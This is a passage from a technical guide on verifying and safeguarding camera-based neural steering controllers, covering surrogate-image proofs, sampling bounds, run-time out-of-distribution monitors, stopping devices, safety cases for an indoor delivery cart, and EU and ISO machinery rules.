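The GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so a proof over their full range does not correspond to any stated range of light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents surrogates whose extra inputs can be physical quantities. For colour images of the braking scene, the extra input is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. The vehicle's state determines the shapes in the picture, and the sun's height then rescales and shifts the values. Training took about 30 seconds.

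Image quality on taxiing was measured by comparing generated images with 1,002 held-out simulator frames. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical pixel error on a scale of 0 to 1, and structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Taxiing surrogate | Weights | RMSE | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Simplified GAN used in the proofs | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
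| New surrogate, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| New surrogate, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The simplified GAN did worse even though its training data included the held-out frames, which gave it an unfair advantage. However, Akinwande and colleagues ran their full verification procedure only on emergency braking, not on taxiing.

The procedure settled all 10,000 cells of the greyscale problem, including 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left open. Of those, 3,867 were safe and one led to a collision. It first looks for collisions by simulation, then computes which states are reachable from each cell, splitting cells where the bounds are too loose. It also works backwards from the collision to find the states that can lead to it. If none of these is reachable from a cell, that cell is safe. The forward calculation settled 2,208 of the 3,867 safe cells, tighter bounds and splitting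 settled 551, the backward calculation 1,105, and analysing several steps together only three. The whole procedure took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

The complete result used the older GAN. With the new surrogate and colour images, the procedure settled 8,175 cells in 550 hours, and nearly all the rest had not yet been analysed. These proofs allow the sun's height to change between frames, which covers more variation than any real drive would involve and makes safety harder to prove.

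### What 381 simulated runs establish

A guarantee based on sampling avoids these calculations. The engineer chooses a distribution of starting states and conditions, runs the simulator N times with independent draws, and measures the share of runs that meet a requirement. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far this share can be from the true probability. The chance that they differ by more than ε is at most:

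2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep this chance below β, set 2e^(−2Nε²) ≤ β. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.999, ε is 0.1 and β is 0.001. Then ln(2,000) is 7.601, and dividing by 0.02 gives 380.05, so 381 runs are enough. The size of the network and the number of pixels do not appear in the formula. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence raises the number of runs needed to 38,005.

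*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied this to TaxiNet with random noise added to the images. The aircraft started 5 m off the centreline with a heading of 10 degrees, and after 100 m it had to be within 1 m of the centreline in at least 90% of runs. It did not meet this requirement in the 381 runs, which took two hours. The researchers then calculated that a limit of 1.9 m would have contained 90% of the runs. Because this share could be off by 10 percentage points, the result guarantees only that the true share of runs within 1.9 m is at least 80%.

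A second formula requires 126 runs and uses the largest deviation among them, which was 2.25 m. This does support the 90% claim. By the same reasoning as for clean laps, 66 runs would have been enough, because 0.9^66 is just under 0.001. With the 381 runs, however, the error limit holds for every distance at once, so the engineer can choose a different distance limit after seeing the results.

Sampling does not rule out rare failures. If the aircraft always fails at one runway intersection, but only 1% of the runs cross it, 99% of the runs can still succeed.

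### How faithful is the surrogate?

These results hold for the surrogate or simulator, and for the real camera only as far as the surrogate is faithful. Nobody has formally proved this faithfulness for any of the cameras above. Fremont and colleagues found failures at an intersection about 1,450 m along their runway. A generator trained on 200 m of runway cannot reproduce an intersection a kilometre further on, so a proof that uses the generator would miss this kind of failure.

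One way to measure a generator's faithfulness is to check for training images it cannot reproduce. For each training image, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* finds the closest image the generator can produce at the same position and heading. Recall is the share of training images with a close match. This measure revealed that one generator produced only images of the gaps between centreline dashes, where the aircraft had been easiest to steer off the taxiway in the stress test.

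Pixel error and structural similarity measure how closely the images match, but a small difference in a painted line can matter more than a large one in the grass. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the controller's outputs on the real and generated images and train the surrogate to reduce the difference between them. To find the pixels that matter, they cover small patches of the image and record how much the controller's output changes.

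Their surrogate takes only the state as input and produces one image per state, which makes the bounds much tighter than with a GAN. Akinwande and colleagues object that it leaves out the changes in light and weather that make the problem hard. One image per state may be enough for a room with fixed lamps and no windows, but the surrogate needs at least one lighting input if the room has a declared range of light.

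The complete braking proof is poor evidence about the car because the images it covers barely resemble the camera's. The GAN that generates them scored only 0.449 for structural similarity on simulated frames, compared with 0.713 for a new greyscale surrogate. The GAN's training data is unpublished, so part of the gap may come from a difference in scenes.

### What a small robot's track would need

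None of these studies used a physical small robot. For the 1:16 car on its 11 m loop, the picture depends on the distance along the track as well as on p and θ. Taking photographs every 20 cm, at five sideways offsets and five headings, would mean placing the car 1,375 times, which would take about 11.5 hours at 30 seconds per placement. Photographing each placement under two lamp settings would add lighting as an input without moving the car again.

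A third state variable also makes the proof take longer to compute. With 128 divisions in each direction, the grid has 2.1 million cells instead of 16,384. At the same time per cell, the 51-hour taxiing calculation would take more than 6,500 hours. Building one surrogate for the straights and one for each bend radius, with the position along each section as an extra input, would take less computing time. This works only if the sections look alike, so the builder should crop out everything above the floor.

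The next step is to compare the network's steering on real and generated images at positions not used in training. If the difference never exceeds 0.3 degrees, the builder can add an error of up to 0.3 degrees either way to the steering at every step of the proof. If 299 randomly chosen held-out positions all stay within this limit, the builder can be 95% confident that at least 99% of positions do. The remaining 1% could still all be in one bend, so extra pictures in the bends are worthwhile.

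The equations of motion need checking too. The physical Donkey Car described earlier turned more sharply to the right than to the left, which a single steering formula for both directions would not reproduce. The equations must also include the delay between image and steering. If someone replaces a lamp or re-tapes a bend, the builder needs new held-out photographs before relying on the proof again.

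## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and stopping safely

If someone replaces a lamp after the tests and proofs are finished, the network still outputs steering angles for images that neither covered. A run-time monitor is a program that checks the network's inputs or outputs during driving and triggers a fall-back, such as stopping, when the steering looks unreliable.

### Four warning signals

An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It does this accurately only for images similar to those it was trained on, so the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, measures how unusual an image is.

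The earlier lighting example used five-pixel images. Suppose an autoencoder has learned only those with a floor of 0.2 and one line pixel of 0.8, and it rebuilds any other image as the closest of these. If a shadow halves the two right-hand floor pixels to 0.1, the autoencoder rebuilds both as 0.2, so the mean squared error is (0.1² + 0.1²)/5 = 0.004.

A monitor can also compare the network with a simple line detector. The detector here finds the brightest pixel and looks up the steering angle the network gives in normal light for a line at that position. In every row below, the line is in the middle and the correct steering is 0 degrees.

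| Image | Network's steering | Reconstruction error | Disagreement with line detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 0° | 0 | 0° |
| Half the light | 1° left | 0.040 | 1° |
| Shadow on the two right-hand pixels | 3° left | 0.004 | 3° |
| Reflection of brightness 0.9 in the far-right pixel | 14° right | 0.074 | 2° |
| Every pixel clipped to 1 | 8° right | 0.520 | No line found |

Halving the light causes ten times as much reconstruction error as the shadow does, but only a third as much steering error. The reflection misleads both the network and the detector, so they output nearly the same dangerous angle.

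A monitor can check for jumps between successive steering outputs without an extra network. Suppose a shadow appears between two frames and makes the steering jump by 3 degrees. In the next frame the steering is just as wrong but the jump is zero, so the monitor can catch the error only in the first frame with the shadow.

Stocco and colleagues chose physical tests using the spread of a network's outputs with dropout switched on. This measure needs a larger network. Suppose five passes over a familiar image give 5.8, 6.1, 6.0, 6.3 and 5.8 degrees, and five passes over an unfamiliar one give 2, 9, 5, 11 and 3. Both average 6 degrees, but the standard deviations are 0.19 and 3.5. The builder can get a similar measure from an ensemble by training several networks from different random starting weights and comparing their outputs.

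### Setting a threshold on normal driving

SelfOracle, an early autoencoder monitor for lane-keeping networks, sets its alarm threshold using only data from normal driving. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors. For one set of images, the curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% on normal images and 0.065 for a rate of 1%.

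Even a 1% false alarm rate means 12 false alarms a minute for a robot that processes 20 images a second. A builder can reduce them by requiring several frames in a row above the threshold, but each extra frame delays the alarm by 50 milliseconds.

Whether the car can afford the delay depends on its stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a shadow makes the 1:16 car steer 3 degrees too far left at 1.4 m/s. It reaches the edge of its lane after 1.0 m, or 0.72 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.49 m, a distance the car would cover in 0.35 seconds at 1.4 m/s. The alarm must therefore reach the motor at least 0.35 seconds before the car would cross the edge. If the first shadowed frame arrives after 50 milliseconds and each frame takes another 60 milliseconds to act on, six frames arrive in time.

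The table assumes that each frame has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold in normal driving and a 70% chance in the shadow, independently of other frames.

| Frames in a row needed | False alarms | Failures missed or caught too late | Longest warning before the lane edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 a minute | 0.1% | 0.61 s |
| 2 | One every 8 minutes | 9% | 0.56 s |
| 3 | One every 14 hours | 35% | 0.51 s |

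Real frames are not independent, since a harmless streak of light may stay in view for ten frames. Requiring two or three flagged frames in a row therefore removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests. A shadow that stays just below the threshold can also go undetected in all six checks. The builder should measure both rates on recorded laps.

Setting the threshold from whole laps avoids assuming that frames are independent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that uses the highest score from each successful run. With 99 clean laps and a 5% limit, the builder sorts the laps' highest scores in ascending order and takes the 95th as the threshold. A new lap under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 5%, that is about one false alarm every 2.6 minutes on the 11 m track.

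This method is called conformal prediction. The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, and it no longer holds if the light on the new lap differs from the light on the 99 laps. A single threshold can also be too strict in some places and too loose in others, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during a robot's task. On a track, bends might need a higher threshold than straights, but the car would have to know where it was.

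### Alarms that came too late

A Duckiebot study shows that computing delays can make a robot stop too late even when its monitor is correct. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, ran an autoencoder-based detector on the robot's Raspberry Pi and drove the robot towards an obstacle 40 times. The robot stopped in time in 35 runs, with a median gap of 14.5 cm.

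In the other five runs the robot hit the obstacle. Before each collision, the camera had captured at least one image that the detector scored highly, but the score arrived after the impact. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that the operating system, which did not guarantee when a program would run, may have caused the delays. With five failures in 40 runs, the true failure rate could be from about 4% to 27%.

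Their threshold was also very sensitive. They set it at the 80th percentile of scores for clear-road images, so about one clear-road image in five would trigger a stop, and the robot would stop repeatedly on a long drive without needing to.

A later version used a Jetson Nano and an operating system with better timing. In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) trained the detector on apparent movement between frames and dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow. The confetti triggered an emergency stop, and the robot completed the clear track without a false alarm. The detector took about 53 milliseconds on average when it ran alone. When it shared the computer with lane following and object detection, the response could take much longer, though always under 800 milliseconds.

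With an 800-millisecond delay, the 1:16 car would travel 1.12 m and leave its lane before it began braking. It would have to drive below about 0.96 m/s to stop within the 1.0 m available. A builder should measure the delay with every program running.

### Predicting lane departures

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three steering networks, three tracks, and changing daylight, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

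| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Each false-alarm rate is the share of three-second stretches of safe driving that triggered an alarm. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. The last column shows the effect of changes in light and weather that left the car driving safely. Under the stricter setting, false alarms were about 26 times as common in these conditions.

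Ensembles did better in a later study, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which compared several monitors on 265 simulated failures. Some failures occurred in bad weather, and others came from deliberately faulty networks driving in ordinary sunshine. The table gives results three seconds before failure. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

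| Monitor | Precision | Failures caught | Failures of faulty networks caught | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 71% | 84% | 81% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 89% | 84% | 81% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 34% | 83% | 88% | 13.6 ms |
| Autoencoder (SelfOracle) | 53% | 64% | 41% | 12.8 ms |

The times are for a desktop processor, so a Jetson Nano would probably be slower. Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold for each monitor using the same failures they evaluated it on, which overstates the performance of all the monitors. The ensembles scored recordings of other networks' drives, so their scores may reflect the unusual positions a faulty network reached rather than its mistakes.

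Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predicted the chance that a physical Donkey Car would be in the right-hand lane of a two-lane track some frames later. Unlike a yes-or-no alarm, this shows how likely a failure is. Of the eight designs they tried, some predict safety directly from recent images, while others first forecast what the camera will record.

The designs' yes-or-no predictions were too unreliable to control a brake. They labelled 25% to 41% of unsafe outcomes as safe when looking 30 frames ahead, and 37% to 48% at 90 frames. More elaborate designs did not clearly help on this car, since a plain convolutional network matched or beat the others on F1, a score combining precision and recall, at all three prediction distances.

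Calibration made the probabilities more useful by adjusting them to match observed outcomes. If a calibrated monitor gives a 90% chance of safety on 100 occasions, the car should stay in its lane on about 90 of them. At 90 frames, calibration cut one design's average gap between predicted and observed safety from 24 to 3 percentage points, but another design still had a gap of 24 points after calibration.

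Mao and colleagues also put a margin of error around each probability. The margins averaged 6 percentage points for predictions 18 frames ahead, and they contained 98.5% of the calibration errors on the Donkey Car, against a target of 95%. The guarantee covers the average of a group of similar predictions, not each prediction, and it holds only if the samples come from independent drives. The team labelled over 10,000 images in 5 to 10 hours, and many of those images probably came from the same drives, so the margins could be too narrow in a new session.

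A well-calibrated monitor may also fail to distinguish dangerous conditions from safe ones. If a car stays in its lane 90% of the time, a monitor that always predicts a 90% chance of staying in the lane is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to stop.

A monitor can also estimate a safety margin in physical units. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) use images to compute a lower limit on such margins, and the true margin is at least that large with a chosen probability. For a path follower, the margin could be the distance to the lane edge. Suppose the monitor estimates 6 cm, and in 95 of 99 calibration runs it never overestimated by more than 4 cm. The lower limit is then 2 cm with 95% probability, and the car could brake when the limit reaches zero.

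The method can also check rules about recent history, such as whether the margin stayed positive for the last two seconds, without retraining for each rule. The limits held at the stated rate on recorded driving from Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. They are reliable only when new drives resemble the calibration drives, so a new lamp can invalidate them too.

A good monitor may not need access to the network's internal values. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared monitors on a road-car planner by how well they ranked failures above safe moments, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that used the planner's internal values. For a small robot, speed and recent steering outputs are therefore a sensible baseline to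 test any more complicated monitor against.

### Familiar images and a shared camera

A robot can steer wrongly even when the camera image looks familiar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that builders should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs, because the best detector of unusual images may not be the best detector of errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that networks usually get some of their own training images wrong. An autoencoder trained on the same images would treat the ones the network gets wrong as normal.

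The autoencoder's 41% result for faulty networks fits this argument. If a network has learned to turn too late at one bend, the images before the bend still look ordinary, so the reconstruction error stays low. A builder should therefore test a monitor on recorded lane departures, including some in normal light, as well as on dark or foggy images.

If glare has erased the path from the picture, a second program that uses the same camera does not help, although a monitor can recognise a white picture and stop the robot. Reflections and false lines are more dangerous because the picture still seems to contain a path. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that their Duckiebot's lane follower, which uses no neural network, can mistake stray lines in heavy snow for road markings.

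### DeepNNCar's changing weights

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to combine a neural network with a line detector, using DeepNNCar, a 1/10-scale car with a Raspberry Pi 3. The method builds on the Simplex architecture, in which a decision program switches from an unproven controller to a simple, trusted one when the system nears an unsafe state.

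Their line detector was not good enough to be the trusted controller. It steered straight if it found both lane lines, turned by the full 30 degrees if it found one, and sent a stop signal if it found neither. It labelled 89.6% of 3,000 test images correctly, but above 0.35 m/s it took the car off the track more often than the network did. The researchers therefore blended the two steering commands:

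steering = network weight × network steering + detector weight × detector steering

The weights add up to 1. The car learned them by trial and error, with a reward for driving fast while both lane lines were visible. The network's weight ended up at about 0.95 on straights and 0.80 in bends.

At 0.65 m/s, the car left the track in the bends 8 times in ten laps using the network alone, and 10 times using the detector alone. When the two were blended with changing weights, it left the track 3 times. Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60% fewer departures than with the network alone and an average speed of about 0.4 m/s, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 m/s for the separate controllers. But if the blended controller and the network alone were equally good, the blended one would still have 3 or fewer of their 11 combined departures about one time in nine by chance. The test track was also used to collect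 training images and learn the weights.

Blending the network's steering with the detector's cannot override a badly wrong network. If the network steers 30 degrees left and the detector 30 degrees right, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still steer the car 18 degrees left. The researchers recommend the method only where occasional departures from the path are acceptable. Bright light also caused reflections that made the detector fail, so the researchers controlled the lighting.

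Two of their simpler measures are easier to reuse. A version with fixed weights slowed the car whenever the controllers disagreed by more than a set amount. The car also limited its top speed so that it travelled no more than 9 cm, the distance it could safely cover before reacting, during one pass of the program. Blending the two controllers took 130 milliseconds a pass, which gives a limit of 0.69 m/s. Either controller alone took about 80 milliseconds.

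### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing is the mildest response to an alarm. Halving the 1:16 car's speed cuts its braking distance from 49 to 12 cm. But a network trained on fast driving may steer badly at low speed, so the builder has to test the slower setting too. Slowing also does not reduce how far the car drifts while crossing a patch of glare of a given length.

Stopping is usually the best response for a small robot on an empty floor. Cutting the throttle may not be enough, because a car that slows at 0.5 m/s² while coasting needs nearly 2 m to stop. The car must also steer while it brakes. If it straightens its wheels in a 60 cm bend, it reaches the edge of its lane after about 45 cm, which is less than its braking distance. Holding the steering angle from just before the first suspicious frame is safer if the bend continues. The car should then wait for a person to restart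 it, because otherwise it may drive back into the same patch of light.

Handing control to a person works better after the car has stopped. If the car is still moving and the person takes one second to react, it travels 1.4 m, and by then the 3-degree error has taken it out of its lane.

These responses work only if the monitor raises an alarm, so the robot also needs a way to stop that does not depend on the network or its camera. Each device below covers only some hazards, and the same stopping-distance formula sets its limits.

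| Device | What it can prevent | Limit on the 1:16 car |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper switch | Continued pushing after contact | Acts only after impact; at 0.5 m/s the impact energy is 0.13 joules |
| Lidar (laser distance sensor) | Hitting walls, legs and boxes | Needs 63 cm of range at 1.4 m/s with a 0.1-second delay; cannot measure lane position from flat tape alone |
| Downward distance sensor 10 cm ahead of the front wheels | Driving off a table | Works only below 0.54 m/s with a 0.05-second delay |
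| Speed limiter in the motor controller | A throttle fault | Does not correct steering |
| Timer that brakes if commands stop arriving | A frozen program | Car travels 28 cm during a 0.2-second wait |

The stop circuit should run on its own small processor, because a busy main computer could delay it, as happened with the Duckiebot's detector. It should also be able to stop the motor regardless of any throttle command from the main program. Standards for protective stops become relevant when the builder argues that the robot is fit for use.

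A builder can test the whole chain by covering the lens, switching off the lamps in a bend, freezing the steering program and placing a box on the track. The builder should run each test at the highest declared speed and record how far the car travels before it stops. As with clean laps, if the car stops safely in 59 out of 59 independent trials of one fault, the builder can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that fault is 5% or less.

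## Making the case for deployment

A builder who has tests, proofs and a monitor must still argue that together they make the robot safe enough for a particular job. The example here is an imaginary indoor delivery cart, with illustrative figures. It follows a marked path round a 60 m loop of office corridor at up to 1 m/s. It weighs 50 kg loaded, so at top speed it has 25 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 1 joule for the 1:16 car.

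### A safety case for a delivery cart

The top claim should state the job and its limits: "The cart is acceptably safe for carrying parcels round the second-floor loop at up to 1 m/s, in 300 to 600 lux, with adults walking in the corridor." The builder has to define "acceptably safe" before testing starts. It could mean, for example, that the cart may stop unnecessarily or occasionally cross a line, but must not injure anyone.

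Two protections support the case for deployment. A camera and neural network keep the cart in its lane, and a laser scanner stops the cart if anything enters a zone in front of it. The scanner has its own processor and direct control of the brakes, so it can still stop the cart if the network steers wrongly.

The lane is 1 m wide and the cart 60 cm, which leaves 20 cm on each side. With a 60 cm wheelbase and a T of 2 seconds, the steering tolerance is about 2 degrees. This tolerance accounts for the front corners, which are 70 cm ahead of the rear axle and swing out as the cart turns.

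| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: a steering error below 2° over any 2 seconds keeps the cart in its lane | Measured dimensions and speed; a steering bias that the builder increases until the cart leaves its lane | Hazards nobody listed, such as someone riding on the cart |
| Data: the images cover the declared light and the whole loop | Image counts by light level, position and offset; a second person's check of the labels | Low winter sun, decorations, a newly polished floor |
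| Network: the steering error stays below 2° | Error on recordings from separate days, plus computed bounds on how much the lamps can change the steering at 300 positions | Reflections, moving shadows, places between the photographs |
| Closed loop: the cart leaves its lane on at most 1% of laps | 299 clean laps, spread over many days | Rare events; laps on one day share the same light |
| Monitoring and stopping: the cart stops before it hits anyone | 59 successful stops for each fault and test object | Glass, objects below the scanner's beam, people who step out close to the cart |

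The 299 laps take about five hours. If the cart then drives 20 laps a day, at a 1% failure rate it would leave its lane about once every five days, so the lap tests alone cannot show that people are safe.

The scanner makes the argument much stronger. Suppose it fails to stop the cart at most 5% of the times it should. If the two failures are independent, both happen on at most 0.05% of laps, or about once in 100 days, and on many of those laps nobody will be in the way. Confidence in this combined figure is at least 90%, not 95%, because either bound could be wrong. Independence is plausible when a reflection misleads the camera, but not when the brakes are worn, because worn brakes would affect every stop.

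The last gap in the table can be calculated from the cart's stopping distance, which is 70 cm with a 0.2-second delay and a deceleration of 1 m/s². If a person steps out 50 cm ahead, the cart hits them at 0.63 m/s with 10 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.7 m/s it would stop in 39 cm, so limiting it to that speed beside doorways would prevent this collision.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The rows on requirements, data and the network follow a University of York method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of written argument based on a template.

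1. **Scoping.** The builder states what the network does in the whole system. The cart's network steers, but it does not detect people.
2. **Safety requirements.** The builder turns this role into measurable limits, such as 2 degrees of steering error between 300 and 600 lux.
3. **Data management.** The builder collects one set of images for training, another for the developers' own tests, and a third that the developers do not use. The builder also has to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
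4. **Model learning.** The developers train the network and record why they chose its design. A small network that a verifier can handle is one such choice.
5. **Model verification.** Testers use the third set of images to check each requirement, and may add mathematical proofs.
6. **Model deployment.** The builder installs the network on the cart, checks that the camera and delays match earlier assumptions, and plans what happens when the network is wrong.

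When a stage fails, the builder returns to an earlier one. If the network steers badly at one bend during stage 5, the cause may be missing images (stage 3) or a requirement that no camera could meet at that bend (stage 2).

AMLAS does not set pass marks, so a well-organised argument can still rely on a weak threshold. It is also hard to show that data is "complete", because a builder can count images taken at 300 lux but not the kinds of reflection that nobody has thought of.

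AMLAS does not cover the scanner, the brakes or the people in the corridor. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, an eight-stage method from the same York programme. SACE covers the whole system in its surroundings, and the AMLAS argument becomes one part of the SACE argument.

### What each method can support

| Claim | Offline test | Closed-loop test | Bounds on images | Bounds on the loop | Monitor |
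|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data cover the declared light | Finds light levels with large errors | Finds places where the cart drives badly | Finds positions where light matters most | No support | Records unfamiliar images after deployment |
| The steering error stays below 2° | Recorded images only | Indirect support | Every lamp setting in the set, at photographed positions, if the error in the reference light is known | Uses this as an input | No support |
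| The cart stays in its lane | Can rule a network out | Limit on the failure rate in tested conditions | Indirect, through the steering tolerance | Every start in the set, if the camera model is accurate | May prevent some departures |
| Unfamiliar light triggers a stop | False and missed alarms on recordings | Stopping distance, including delay | No support | No support | Does the job, but needs its own tests |
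| The cart does not hit people | No support | Stopping trials with test objects | No support | Only if the model includes people and the scanner | No support |

The cart's safety case does not use bounds on the 60 m loop. A camera model of the loop would need 7,500 photographs at the spacing suggested for the 11 m track, and about 63 hours of placing the cart by hand. That work would strengthen the lane-keeping claim, but the largest remaining risk is a person stepping out in front of the cart, so the time would be better spent on stopping trials.

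### Steering or stopping as the safety function

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure that removes or reduces a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk.

Whether the cart's steering fits this definition depends on what else protects people. If the scanner stops the cart before it reaches anyone, inside or outside the lane, steering is an ordinary function because a steering error only delays a parcel. If there is a descending staircase beside the path, the scanner's horizontal beam passes over the drop. Only the network then keeps the cart from falling on someone below, so steering is a safety function on that stretch. A raised kerb along the edge would make steering an ordinary function again.

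Builders have a strong practical reason to rely on the scanner for safety. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires people detection to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Showing that a network meets this limit through driving tests alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years. The 299 clean laps show only that the cart leaves its lane less than about 0.6 times an hour. Safety scanner manufacturers can instead analyse the failure rates of known parts and build in circuits that check each other.

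The Machinery Regulation also requires that a steering failure in autonomous mobile machinery not affect the machine's safety. A cart whose only protection is its steering network would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

### Rules for mobile robots

In a warehouse or factory, the cart would come under ISO 3691-4. The standard covers braking, speed control, stability and people detection, but does not prescribe a navigation method. It also covers the building, and requires extra precautions where a truck passes too close to a wall for a person to step aside.

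ISO 13482 is the closer match for a robot that works among the public. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry, and excludes toys and industrial robots. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but following a recognised standard is usually the easiest way to show that a machine complies with the law.

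In the EU, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. EU law treats anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use as its manufacturer, so a college that builds a cart for its own corridors has a manufacturer's duties. The regulation excludes machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion probably covers an experimental track car but not a cart that delivers parcels every day.

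Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. Where relevant, it also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive alerts and stop the machine remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article, gives the example of a robot mower that learns as it works and must not extend its mowing to the pavement. The manufacturer must ensure that the machine records data on its software's safety decisions and keeps the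 data for a year.

It is unclear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving, because the regulation does not define the term. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification services, says it probably does, even if training ended before the machine went on sale. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, also says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification. The regulation's wording somewhat supports a narrower reading, since "self-evolving" would add nothing if it applied to every trained network. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a builder can avoid it by keeping machine learning out of the safety functions, as the cart does.

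### The AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed how they apply to machinery. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses |
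| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |

The main AI requirements for machinery will therefore be in the Machinery Regulation, not in the AI Act, but the Commission still has to write them. In the meantime, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

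Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls this a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The gap is real, but moving machinery out of the AI Act did not cause all of it, because other regulated products also have to wait until August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The larger risk for machinery is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker rules.

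The Digital Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the European Union explains that automation or convenience alone does not count. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. On a plain reading, if the cart ran beside an unprotected staircase, its network would be a safety component even if the builder described it as a convenience. The network would be high-risk only if the cart also needed outside assessment.

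### Standards for road vehicles

A car cannot rely on a protective stop in the same way. At 30 m/s it needs well over 50 m to stop, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. Keeping to the lane therefore helps protect people, and four documents cover different ways it can fail.

| Document | Subject | Example for a lane-following car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A broken camera cable freezes the picture |
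| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards when nothing has broken | Low sun hides the lane markings from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components | The training images include too few wet roads |
| UL 4600 (2023) | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | The argument omits what happens after the car stops |

Most lighting failures fall under ISO 21448 because they occur even when the camera, computer and program all work as designed. Ghalan and colleagues point out that all four documents depend on engineers being able to list the ways a component may fail, which is hardest for the networks that drive best from camera images.

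In driver assistance, the driver takes over if the system fails. Engineers can limit how hard the system turns the wheel and apply the strictest safety requirements to the limiter instead of the network. UN Regulation 79, on steering, follows this principle by requiring that a driver be able to override the system with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kg.

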